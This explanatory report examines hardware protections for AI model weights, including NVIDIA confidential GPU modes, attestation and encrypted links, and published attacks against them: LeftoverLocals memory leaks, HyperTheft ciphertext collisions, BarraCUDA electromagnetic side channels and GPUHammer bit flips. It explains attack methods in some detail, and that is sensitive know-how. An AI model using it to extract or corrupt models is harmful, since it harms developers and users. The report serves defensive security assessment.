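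Before any program can run, someone has to mark the GPU as ready, normally after checking its attestation report. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key derived from the secret in its fuses and the measurements of its firmware, so changed firmware produces a different key. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and checks with NVIDIA that none of the other certificates has been revoked. It then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values.

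A developer can run the verifier inside the CVM or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS stores each challenge for 24 hours and rejects repeats, but according to Nertney, only the server that handled the first request keeps that record. So the developer should also check the challenge.

Customers can also set the ready flag by hand, without checking anything. In a related known issue, a GPU in developer mode starts with the flag already set (NVIDIA, 2025). Developer mode reopens performance counters that could leak information. Attestation would fail on a GPU in this mode, but a customer who skipped it could run a model there without noticing.

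### Why the GPU depends on another company's processor

This design relies heavily on the CVM, which holds the weights in plaintext before encrypting them and sending them to the GPU. The CVM also holds the session keys, can configure the GPU, and often decides whether to accept the GPU's report. An attacker who can read the CVM's memory can copy the weights even if the GPU works as NVIDIA designed it. On H100 and Blackwell systems, Intel or AMD technology protects that memory, and researchers have repeatedly broken AMD's protection using the access a malicious host would have.

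In the steps above, the CVM verifies the GPU, but the GPU does not verify the CVM. A key broker therefore needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU. Even two valid reports do not prove that the chips are in the same machine, and researchers later exploited this gap by using attestations from GPUs in other machines.

NVIDIA has loosened its requirements for the processor. In 2023 Nertney listed Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) no longer listed Arm and required only SEV from AMD. It recommended SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. Developers protecting model weights should treat that recommendation as a requirement, because a host that can alter the CVM's memory may be able to alter the program that handles the plaintext.

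### What the H100 left unencrypted

NVIDIA did not encrypt the H100's own memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA considered them out of reach of common physical tools such as interposers. That reasoning is reasonable for physical attacks, but an attacker who got around the GPU's access rules would find the weights in plaintext.

NVIDIA delivered less protection for NVLink, the connection between GPUs, than it had described. In 2023, Nertney discussed eavesdropping on PCIe and NVLink together and wrote that the GPU had encryption engines on all paths in and out. The first releases allowed only one GPU per CVM, so there was no traffic between GPUs to protect. When NVIDIA added a mode for eight Hopper GPUs, called Protected PCIe, it left NVLink unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA confirms this in its August 2025 release notes.

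On Hopper, models too big for one GPU need this mode, and these probably include the models most worth stealing. NVLink normally carries mostly intermediate results, though some set-ups also copy weights over it. One CVM gets all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, so other customers can't access the traffic. NVIDIA also includes the switches in attestation. The traffic could still be exposed to attackers who can tap the hardware or take over a switch.

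Protected PCIe cannot change its encryption keys while the CVM is running. NVIDIA warns that someone with physical or administrator access could record the encrypted PCIe traffic and try to break it, and tells customers to restart the CVM when they want new keys. Because the traffic is encrypted with 256-bit AES, this is a much smaller concern than the plaintext on NVLink.

NVIDIA had also planned to let several CVMs share one GPU, but the modes in its August 2025 release assign only whole GPUs. Assigning whole GPUs helps protect weights because it rules out attacks by another customer on the same chip.

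### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory depends on the product. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition encrypts transactions between the GPU and its external memory. The entry for the B200 is almost identical but lacks that statement. The difference makes sense physically because the RTX card has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where an attacker could conceivably insert an interposer, while the B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's.

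NVIDIA doesn't expressly deny that the B200 encrypts its memory, so the question isn't fully settled, but those notes give developers no basis for claiming that it does. Jain and colleagues are probably right about the large data-centre chips but wrong about Blackwell as a whole. *Confidential LLM Inference* made the opposite claim about the B100, which NVIDIA's notes do not cover.

Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use it came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs and was told that support would come in a later release. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per confidential VM. With a newer driver, B200 and B300 servers now support confidential mode across up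 to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

NVIDIA tested confidential mode on a B300 server running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and found that it reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. NVIDIA had left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper to preserve speed, but judging by these figures, that reason mostly no longer applies.

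Blackwell should eventually do without the staging buffer too. Under a standard called TDISP, the CVM verifies the GPU and then lets it read the CVM's private memory directly, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support this. As of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, Hopper and Blackwell still used the staging buffer, and Linux gained only initial support for the new method in February 2026. With direct access, NVIDIA would no longer have to protect each kind of data separately in software. But the CVM's security would also come to depend on the GPU's, because a compromised GPU could read whatever the CVM had shared with it.

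The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the rack and its interconnects form a single security domain. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so customers would depend on one manufacturer, whereas H100 customers depended on two. That makes the system simpler to assess, but a mistake by NVIDIA could affect both the CPUs and the GPUs. NVIDIA lists GPU memory as protected, which could mean that the memory is encrypted or only that access to it is controlled.

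| GPU | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access controls |
| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted in newer software, up to eight GPUs | Not settled; probably plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | One GPU per CVM as of August 2025 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Inside the claimed security domain | Inside the claimed security domain | "Protected", by an unstated method |

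### The IBM and Ohio State study

NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware and much of the software behind its confidential mode closed. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State investigated how the mode works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, released in 2025 and presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They added logging to the driver code that NVIDIA had published. For the closed parts, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software calls, with their own version and watched which keys it used. They checked their interpretation against NVIDIA's patents. The test server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, only one of which they could assign to a CVM.

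The researchers first tested how much the GPU hides from the host. A program acting as a malicious host read the whole 16 MB window onto the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94 percent) returned a value. In confidential mode, 1,042 did. That drop is impressive, and it is a better measure than the one in the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which credit NVIDIA with hiding 99.78 percent of the control registers. The slides' figure is the share of reads that returned zero, and many of those addresses gave no value in normal mode either. NVIDIA publishes little about what the fields that are still readable do, and the researchers asked it to explain them.

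They then traced how data crosses the PCIe link and identified six separate paths.

| Path | What the host can see or change | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Queue information in plaintext; the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands | Encryption of the commands themselves |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing that gives away large transfers | Encryption of the contents |
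| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs | Encryption of the reports; faults are rare |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals on the channel that sets this up | Signatures, which let the GPU reject altered commands |
| Wiping of freed GPU memory | The wiping commands, and completion signals that the host can alter | Signatures on the commands |
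| CUDA, which carries programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and model weights travel through it. The researchers could see which keys the closed-source CUDA software fetched, but not how it protected each kind of data. They call their account of that protection "reasoned speculation". The study therefore didn't establish that weights are safe in transit, though it found no leak of weights and none of its experiments recovered a customer's data. In their slides, the researchers conclude that NVIDIA secures bulk data, which goes somewhat beyond what they could observe.

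Most of the exposed information concerns what the GPU is doing. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of management command and found that the plaintext parts of a message sometimes revealed its type. They also timed all 4,394 transfers through the management processor over the life of one CVM, and found that 4,096-byte transfers took visibly longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less. This information might help someone guess a model's structure, but it doesn't contain the weights.

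The weakness in memory wiping is more relevant to model weights. When a program frees GPU memory, the security processor overwrites it and signals that it has finished. That processor can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signal is sent unencrypted and the host can tamper with it. The driver might then treat memory as wiped when it still contains data. The researchers did not test whether anyone could read leftover data this way, and the GPU's access rules would still stop the host from reading it.

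The researchers attribute the gaps to older software. NVIDIA added its confidential mode to many existing ways of moving data and has to adapt each one separately. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but neither the paper nor the slides mention a reply. In newer drivers, NVIDIA gave memory wiping two keys of its own. One was still unused, and the researchers guess it may eventually encrypt the wiping commands. They don't claim their report prompted the change.

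### When a healthy GPU fails attestation

NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each release of the driver and one for each release of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The GPU's report identifies both versions. The verifier downloads the two matching files, checks their signatures and compares their values with those in the report.

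In a rented server, the customer chooses the driver, which runs inside the CVM and also supplies part of the GPU's firmware at start-up, while the cloud provider normally maintains the VBIOS. If a flaw is in the part that comes with the driver, the customer can install the fix without waiting for the provider, which is an improvement on Intel's arrangement for processor patches. For a VBIOS flaw, the customer normally has to wait for the provider, as with Intel's patches.

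An old version with a known flaw still matches its own manifest. NVIDIA can withdraw its approval by revoking certificates, because verifiers use its online service to check the certificates for both manifests and GPU identities. Revoking a GPU's identity certificate shuts out only that GPU, while revoking the certificate that signed a manifest would make verifiers reject the manifest. Developers do not have to wait for NVIDIA to revoke a certificate, because the key broker can refuse old versions itself. Nertney warns that developers who verify reports offline may have out-of-date revocation data.

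Attestation can also fail on a GPU that nobody has tampered with, as NVIDIA explains in an undated notice. If part of a Hopper GPU's memory is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable the affected channel by programming fuses in the chip, which avoids sending the GPU back. The repair changes the hardware measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as legitimate, so the repaired GPUs failed attestation. The notice's title gives 550.90.12 as the last affected version, but the list inside also includes 550.113.

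NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver. It suggests that customers who see failures before they upgrade cite the notice to their security teams as confirmation that the cause is a hardware change and not a breach. But security teams cannot tell from the notice why a particular GPU failed, since a compromised one could also produce a mismatch. It is safer to withhold the decryption key, install the newer driver and attest again. This takes the server out of service temporarily, and when many GPUs fail at once, the operator will be under pressure to make an exception.

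### Certificates and outside reviews

Attestation checks the GPU against NVIDIA's own reference values, so a cautious developer will also want an independent assessment of the design. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave certifications outside the scope of their paper. By October 2025, no Intel, AMD or Arm platform had been through a Common Criteria evaluation, so no Common Criteria certificate could have covered a complete confidential GPU system built on one. A certificate for the GPU alone would leave out the confidential VM, and a FIPS validation would cover even less. A developer who calls these GPUs certified should be able to name the certificate and the firmware version, and say whether the evaluators tested confidential mode.

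The IBM and Ohio State study is an independent review of the H100, but its scope is narrow. It covers two driver versions and a single GPU per CVM, and discusses multi-GPU operation and direct memory access only conceptually. It includes no NVLink traffic, and the researchers could not see inside the firmware. For the CPU, the study cites security reviews that Google published of AMD's security processor in 2022 and of Intel TDX in 2023, which are useful evidence about the CVM but not about the GPU.

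### Google's confidential TPU

On 9 November 2026 Google announced a confidential version of its TPU, the AI chip it designs for its own data centres. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the new system, the TPU 8tx, combines an existing TPU with AMD EPYC processors. AMD's SEV protects the host and checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving the TPU direct access to protected memory. This seems closer to TDISP than to the H100's staging buffer.

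AMD claims that prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, with hardware isolation while the TPU is running. This wording suggests the same division as on the H100, where weights are encrypted outside the chip and protected only by access controls inside it. That is a guess, because Google has not published important security details.

Google did not use its own server processor, Axion, here and hasn't explained why. TechRadar points out that Google's confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel processors, so an Axion version would have needed a new security stack. AMD says Google's experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. That counts in favour of the AMD half, but the claim comes from the company selling it, and the review was not of the TPU.

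Google will let selected customers install the system in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the technology lowers the risk that the people who physically operate the machines will reach sensitive data, even in a third party's building. Whether it does depends heavily on how well AMD's memory protection resists someone who can open the server. Customers could not yet test this because, according to Google's documentation, TPUs still could not be attached to its confidential virtual machines.

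## LeftoverLocals and the first attacks that recovered weights, 2024 to 2025

Most GPUs have no confidential mode. If two people share one, only the ordinary separation between programs keeps each from reading the other's data. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals*, published on 16 January 2024, disclosed a flaw in that separation (CVE-2023-4969) on GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers from data the chatbot had left in the GPU. Some weights leaked as well, though far too few to copy the model. Other researchers did recover weights around the same time, but from much smaller models and by quite different methods.

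### What stays behind in local memory

Each of a GPU's many compute units has its own small, fast memory, called local memory (NVIDIA calls it shared memory). Reading from the GPU's main memory is slow, so a program that needs the same numbers repeatedly copies them into local memory first. Matrix multiplication, which is most of a language model's computation, typically works this way. The program divides the matrices into small tiles, copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into local memory, multiplies them, and moves on to the next pair.

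GPUs run software as a series of short programs called kernels, often one for each layer of a model. They generally finish one kernel before starting the next, even when the two belong to different users. Each kernel receives a share of local memory when it starts. The affected GPUs did not clear that memory first, so a kernel could read data the previous one had left there.

Trail of Bits attributes this partly to history. GPUs were originally used for graphics, where speed mattered a great deal and a leak seldom did serious harm. Vendors changed their designs often and published little documentation. Programming standards don't specify what happens when a program reads memory it has not yet written. They call this "undefined behaviour", and well-written programs avoid it. The GPU doesn't check for such reads or log them, so a victim has almost no way to notice the theft.

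The attacker needs to run GPU programs on the same machine while the victim is working, but doesn't normally need administrator rights. The code that reads the leftover data can be shorter than ten lines. An attack from a web page appears not to work, because WebGPU, the browser interface that lets pages run GPU programs, clears local memory first.

### Listening to a chatbot

In *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of the disclosure, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card with 84 compute units that each have 64 KB of local memory. The attack could read all of this memory, about 5.5 MB, each time it ran. The victim was a WizardLM model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to five bits per weight and running in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. The attack leaked about 181 MB over one query,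 apparently 5.5 MB for each of the model's 33 layers.

The attack first identifies the model. At each layer, the attacker can collect about 2.5 MB of weights and about 2.5 MB of inputs. This gives about 80 MB of weights across all layers, which the researchers considered plenty to recognise a published model. The attacker then downloads the complete model from the internet. The researchers assumed identification would be straightforward and do not report testing it against a large collection of models.

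In the second step, the attacker recovers the text. A language model's last layer multiplies a large matrix of weights by a short vector, and the result determines the next token. In this model the matrix was about 128 MB and the vector about 4 KB. The whole vector fits in local memory, so the attacker can steal all of it, take the matrix from the downloaded copy of the model and multiply the two. Repeating this for each token reproduces the answer.

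The reconstructed answers contained errors but were still easy to follow. Some tokens appeared twice or went missing, depending on when the attacker's and victim's kernels ran, and in one case the attacker recovered "Facebook" where the model had produced a different name.

However, the researchers had modified the victim's copy of llama.cpp. The version they started from did not keep the whole vector in local memory during this multiplication, so they replaced the routine with one that did. They argue that their routine follows normal GPU programming practice and that the attack would have worked on the original with more complicated algebra. Both claims are plausible, but the demonstration doesn't show that an attacker could have read answers from an unmodified copy of llama.cpp.

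### How much of the model leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf's attack leaked both the model's answers and some of its weights. An answer passes through local memory in pieces of about 4 KB, each small enough to steal whole, while the weights of the last layer alone are some 30,000 times larger than one piece. A leak can therefore expose everything a chatbot tells its users but very little of the model.

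A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

| Leaked in one query | Size | Compared with 14 GB | Compared with 3.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 181 MB | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| The weights among them | About 80 MB | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Nobody measured how many queries it would take to steal the whole model, but there are good reasons to think it would be many more than the 77 (or 19 at 4 bits) that come from dividing 14 GB by 181 MB. More than half of the 181 MB is not weights. After each layer, the attacker finds whatever the kernel was using when it finished. The same software working through the same matrices in the same order will probably leave much the same tiles behind each time, so further queries would mostly return weights the attacker already had. The numbers in local memory may be in a different format from those in the model file, so a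 megabyte of one may not correspond to a megabyte of the other. The attacker would also have to work out where each tile belongs.

The researchers did not have to solve these problems because the model was public. If it had been secret, the attacker would have had only fragments of the weights and no copy to download, and this method of reading the answers would also have failed. For comparison, RAND doubted that one percent of a model's weights would be much use to a thief.

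LeftoverLocals could still harm a company with secret weights. It leaked real weights from one user to another, and a patient attacker might find a way to make the victim's software leave different tiles behind. But the experiment showed an attacker stealing a conversation, so developers should not cite it as a demonstration that someone can steal a model this way.

### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested each GPU by running one program that filled local memory with a known number and another that looked for that number. They tried 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. They did not see it on the Imagination device they tested, but Google told them it had seen the leak on other Imagination devices. Some Arm devices returned nonzero values, which Arm reviewed and attributed to something other than a leak between programs. An Intel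 machine returned only zeros.

The one NVIDIA card in the tests, a GeForce RTX 4070, did not show the leak, and NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected. CERT/CC, the American centre that coordinated the disclosure, also records that the researchers did not observe the problem on NVIDIA devices. This is good news for most AI developers, but the tests did not include an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, so the evidence for those is NVIDIA's own statement. Earlier academic work had found NVIDIA GPUs leaking local memory between programs, and Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have dealt with the problem as a result.

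The AMD devices in the tests were also consumer products, but AMD's security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists the Instinct MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X data-centre chips among the products that need a fix. AMD sells the MI300X for running large AI models, so the vulnerability affected hardware on which a developer might put valuable weights.

It is less clear whether the leak affected cloud customers. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that large cloud providers let customers share a GPU in the vulnerable way, since they usually rent out whole GPUs or use technology that physically divides them. The firm had no conclusive evidence, because providers publish so little about these systems. It saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers, which many companies use to keep programs apart. AMD's bulletin also gives separate fixes for leaks between virtual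 machines on the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests the company did not consider virtual machines a sufficient barrier on those chips.

### The fixes and what they cost

In principle, the fix is simply to clear local memory between kernels, but the GPU has to treat the computation and the clearing as one step. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD cards already cleared local memory, but it did so by launching a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could get into the queue ahead of it.

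| Vendor | Fix | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Changes in the A17 and M3 chips; apparently a patch for at least one older iPad | In January 2024 a MacBook Air with the M2 chip still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices | In January 2024 other devices might still have been affected |
| Imagination | New release of its driver kit | Available to device makers since December 2023 |
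| AMD | Optional operating mode, off by default | By July 2025 available for many products, with some desktop drivers planned for October 2025 |

Trail of Bits gave vendors 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes. Apple replied three days before publication. AMD had no fix ready and began releasing one in May 2024.

AMD's fix is a new mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them (presumably local memory too, since that is what leaked). An administrator has to turn it on. The mode slows heavily shared machines the most, because more of their processes would otherwise run at the same time, and those machines also most need the protection.

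The fixes also arrived over a long period. In May 2024, AMD released an update for the MI300X to address leaks between virtual machines, but it did not release one for the MI210 until June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. AMD tells customers with some older data-centre cards, including the MI25 and Radeon PRO V620, to contact the company.

The mode is off by default, so a developer who checks only the driver version could conclude that a server is safe when it still leaks. A developer who claims that an AMD server is safe should state that the mode is on and explain how they know, or state that nobody else uses the GPU.

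Software developers could protect themselves by having every kernel overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends, but renting a whole GPU is easier. A compiler may remove the overwriting step because nothing reads the zeros, and much of the GPU code in an AI system is in libraries that the developer did not write.

### Recovering weights from encrypted memory

Researchers stole weights from hardware before 2024, mostly from small chips. *BarraCUDA*, which appeared in December 2023, lists eight earlier extractions from microcontrollers and from FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. *Hermes Attack* (2020) claimed in its full title to steal models "with lossless inference accuracy". The next two attacks were new because one overcame memory encryption and the other overcame the parallel arithmetic of a GPU.

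Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, attacked neural networks running on a CPU inside AMD's SEV, from the position of a malicious host. The host cannot decrypt the CVM's memory, but on AMD systems it can read the encrypted contents. The encryption follows the formula

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where v is the value, a its address in memory, T(a) a mask computed from the address, P the encryption function and ⊕ a bit-by-bit combination. Nothing in the formula changes over time. If the CVM writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext stays the same, and the host learns that the value did not change. Yuan and colleagues call this a ciphertext collision.

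The collisions come from the intermediate results the program writes as it computes, not from the weights, which it loads into memory before it starts computing. The intermediate results are fractional numbers that should seldom repeat exactly, but neural networks contain steps that turn many different inputs into the same output. One very common step, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. The pattern of repeats therefore depends indirectly on the weights, but it doesn't contain enough information to calculate each weight.

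To get around this, the researchers trained a separate neural network to turn a record of collisions into weights for a simple substitute model, rather than recover the original weights. They made many small models for related tasks, recorded the collisions from each, and rewarded the network for producing weights that made the substitute do the same task. They then gave it a record from a victim model whose task was not among those used in training. For a task with two possible answers, one run of the victim was enough, and the attacker did not have to send it any queries.

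| Victim model | Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Telling two handwritten digits apart | 94–98% | 87–89% |
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| ResNet | Photographs, two classes (CIFAR10) | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet | Photographs, ten classes (ImageNet) | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 substitutes voting | Photographs, ten classes (ImageNet) | 90–95% | 91–94% |

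Yuan and colleagues summarise their results as 77 to 97 percent accuracy, a range that excludes their simplest ten-class attempt. The victim models had to distinguish only two or ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, and random guessing would score 50 percent on the two-class tasks.

Much of the evidence also rests on simulation. SEV-Step, the tool for recording individual memory writes, did not work with the firmware that the researchers' AMD system needed, so they simulated its output in software for every type of victim model except the Vision Transformer. They report that the simulation matched the real tool on programs that both could handle, and that the attack still worked well when they discarded 63 of every 64 writes. For the Vision Transformer, a relative of today's language models, they used a coarser tool called CipherLeak and generated weights only for the attention layers, assuming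 that the rest of the model was public.

The substitute is useful to a thief even when it is less accurate than the victim. An attacker who also had suitable images could query the victim, train the substitute further on its answers, and match the victim's accuracy with queries amounting to about 15 percent of the victim's training data, compared with at least 80 percent when starting from scratch. *HyperTheft* is therefore direct evidence, at least for small classifiers, against a developer's claim that nobody can obtain a model that does the same job. It does not refute the narrower claim that nobody can copy the weights, because the attack did not copy them.

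Intel's TDX returns zeros when other software on the machine tries to read a CVM's encrypted memory, which blocks this attack by a host without physical access. Someone who taps the memory bus can still see the ciphertext. The researchers suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results so that they stop repeating, but did not test whether a model would remain accurate.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on SGX, an older Intel technology. The attacker watches which parts of memory a neural network uses and calculates weights from the pattern. The attack recovered all the first-layer weights of a small network, with an average error below 1 percent. Unlike *HyperTheft*, it estimates the victim's actual weights, though it recovers those of deeper layers only in part and under specific conditions.

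### Recovering weights from a GPU's emissions

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered exact weights from GPUs by measuring the chips' electromagnetic emissions. Their targets were NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computer boards for products such as cameras and drones. The attacker owns or has stolen the device, and can open it, remove the heatsink and place a probe beside the chip. The attacker also knows the model's structure and the inputs.

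The attack uses the fact that a GPU has to add up a long sum in steps. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the chip computes

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

and each new value of s flips some bits in a register, which slightly changes the signal. The attacker knows the input and the previous sum. For every possible value of the next weight, the attacker calculates what the new sum would be and how strong a signal it should produce, and then compares these predictions with recordings of millions of runs. The right value is the one whose predictions fit the recordings best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. For 16-bit weights between −5 and 5 there are about 35,000 values to try.

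| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to calculate each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The researchers recovered two layers of a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, which amounts to well under one percent of the model. They had filled it with random weights instead of using a trained copy. Two layers don't make a working model, so there is no accuracy figure. A later survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), treated the result as evidence that even closed-source commercial GPU platforms are susceptible. That is fair, but the result is not a finding about data-centre GPUs.

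NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. There is no patch, but shielding would weaken the signal. Performing the multiplications in a random order would make the recordings harder to use, though it would slow the model down.

Confidential mode may not help either, because the GPU has to compute on plaintext. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" attacks from its promise for the H100 and gives opening the chip package as an example, but Horvath and colleagues did not open the package. A developer would have to ask NVIDIA whether the promise covers a probe placed next to the chip.

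### Would either attack work on a frontier model?

Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the computing resources to extract a whole model, but thought a well-funded company or state could do it. They expected an attacker to need the same number of recordings regardless of how many layers were attacked. For data-centre GPUs, they proposed placing several probes over the chip, because a large GPU spreads the work over many more processing units than a Jetson does.

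Three of them have since contributed to a much more pessimistic study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). It simulated an attacker who sees the leaked signal without noise and tries to recover complete trained models. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. A simple network with 8 layers took 5,000, and VGG-11, with 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which the study counts as 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. Recovering an AES encryption key takes fewer than ten under the same conditions.

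These figures are for recovering a model that works about as well as the original. Recovering the exact weights was harder, and even simple networks could need more than 150,000 recordings. With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings, roughly consistent with the earlier measurements on the Jetson Nano.

Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how neural networks process data. A cipher scrambles its input, so every step handles data that varies widely, which helps an attacker tell one guess from another. A classifier gradually discards detail until only the answer remains, so the data in deeper layers varies less. Computers also round fractional numbers, so adding a small product to an already large sum may leave the sum unchanged, and several candidate weights then give exactly the same result. Using realistic inputs instead of random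 ones helped with the reduced variation.

The earlier expectation that deeper layers would need no extra recordings therefore looks wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model in the LeftoverLocals experiment had 33 layers, so even a small language model is deeper than the network on which the perfect attacker failed. The calculation would also take a long time. At six minutes per weight, 7 billion weights would take about 80,000 years on one machine, or one year on 80,000 machines. This is a rough estimate because it ignores both better algorithms and the extra difficulty of deeper layers. A frontier model would presumably have far more weights.

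A simulation of one family of methods can't prove that recovering a model's exact weights from such signals is impossible. Qaiss and colleagues say that practical attacks on modern models need new approaches, and somebody may find one. For now, full recovery under realistic conditions is an open problem.

*HyperTheft* has a different limitation, since its attacker has to train many models that resemble the victim. That takes little compute for a classifier of handwritten digits, but an attacker who could train dozens of frontier language models would have little reason to steal one. Yuan and colleagues describe the Vision Transformer as "extremely large" and didn't attempt to recover all of it. The attacker also has to see encrypted intermediate results, and on a server with a confidential GPU most intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, where the host can't read them even in encrypted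 form.

A malicious host would probably do better to steal the decryption key than to read the weights from a running model. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier attacks used the same ciphertext patterns to recover entire cryptographic keys, because each bit of a key directly affects what the program writes to memory. A key is short, and a thief who can use it to decrypt the original file has less reason to worry about errors in recovering individual weights. The difficulty of reading weights from a running model is therefore a poor reason to trust a system whose CVM also handles the decryption key.

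### A separation that nobody had evaluated

A formal evaluation against a written requirement missed the flaw in the TPMs that failed in 2019. In the case of LeftoverLocals, by contrast, Trail of Bits knew of no common security specification for how GPUs should handle sensitive data and no portable test that would catch even a simple memory leak. Customers had assumed that because CPUs keep users' data separate, GPUs did too.

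Vulkan, a widely used programming interface for GPUs, already required implementations to uphold any guarantee the operating system makes about whether one process can see another's memory. Several of the affected platforms supported Vulkan but broke this rule. The Khronos Group, which maintains Vulkan, responded that it was exploring changes to its specifications and conformance tests.

A developer who wrote in 2023 that other users of a shared GPU could not read its weights would probably have had no test result to cite. The statement was false for affected AMD GPUs. LeftoverLocals did not disprove it for NVIDIA GPUs, but the developer could not have known that from the evidence available at the time, and researchers attacked NVIDIA's GPU memory in other ways from July 2025. With either vendor, the developer could have avoided the problem by renting the whole GPU and claiming only that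 no other customer's programs run on it while the weights are there.

Trail of Bits published its test programs, so developers who share GPUs can check for this leak themselves. A clean result applies only to the driver and settings tested, so the test needs repeating after every update and, on AMD hardware, after any change to the optional mode.

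## Attacks on GPU memory and server management hardware, July 2025 to October 2026

LeftoverLocals did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, but in July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that one user of an NVIDIA card could change another user's data. Within a year the same group had copied the weights of language models from a card that attacker and victim shared. Both attacks use Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. They worked on workstation and desktop cards, which use GDDR6 memory and have no confidential mode. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, called HBM.

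### Flipping bits in someone else's model

A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The chip activates a row to read it, and each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes the charge in every row at regular intervals, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The program never reads or writes the neighbouring row, so the access rules that keep it out of other users' memory do not prevent the flip.

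Memory makers have known about Rowhammer since 2014. Newer chips look for rows with unusually many activations and refresh their neighbours early. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows at once, and attackers exploit that limit by mixing in accesses to decoy rows.

GPUs were a harder target than CPUs because their memory refreshes faster and NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) overcame both problems on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attack produced only eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip), but that was enough to reduce the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80 percent.

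A few bit flips can do so much damage because of how computers store fractional numbers. A common 16-bit format uses five of its bits for an exponent. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

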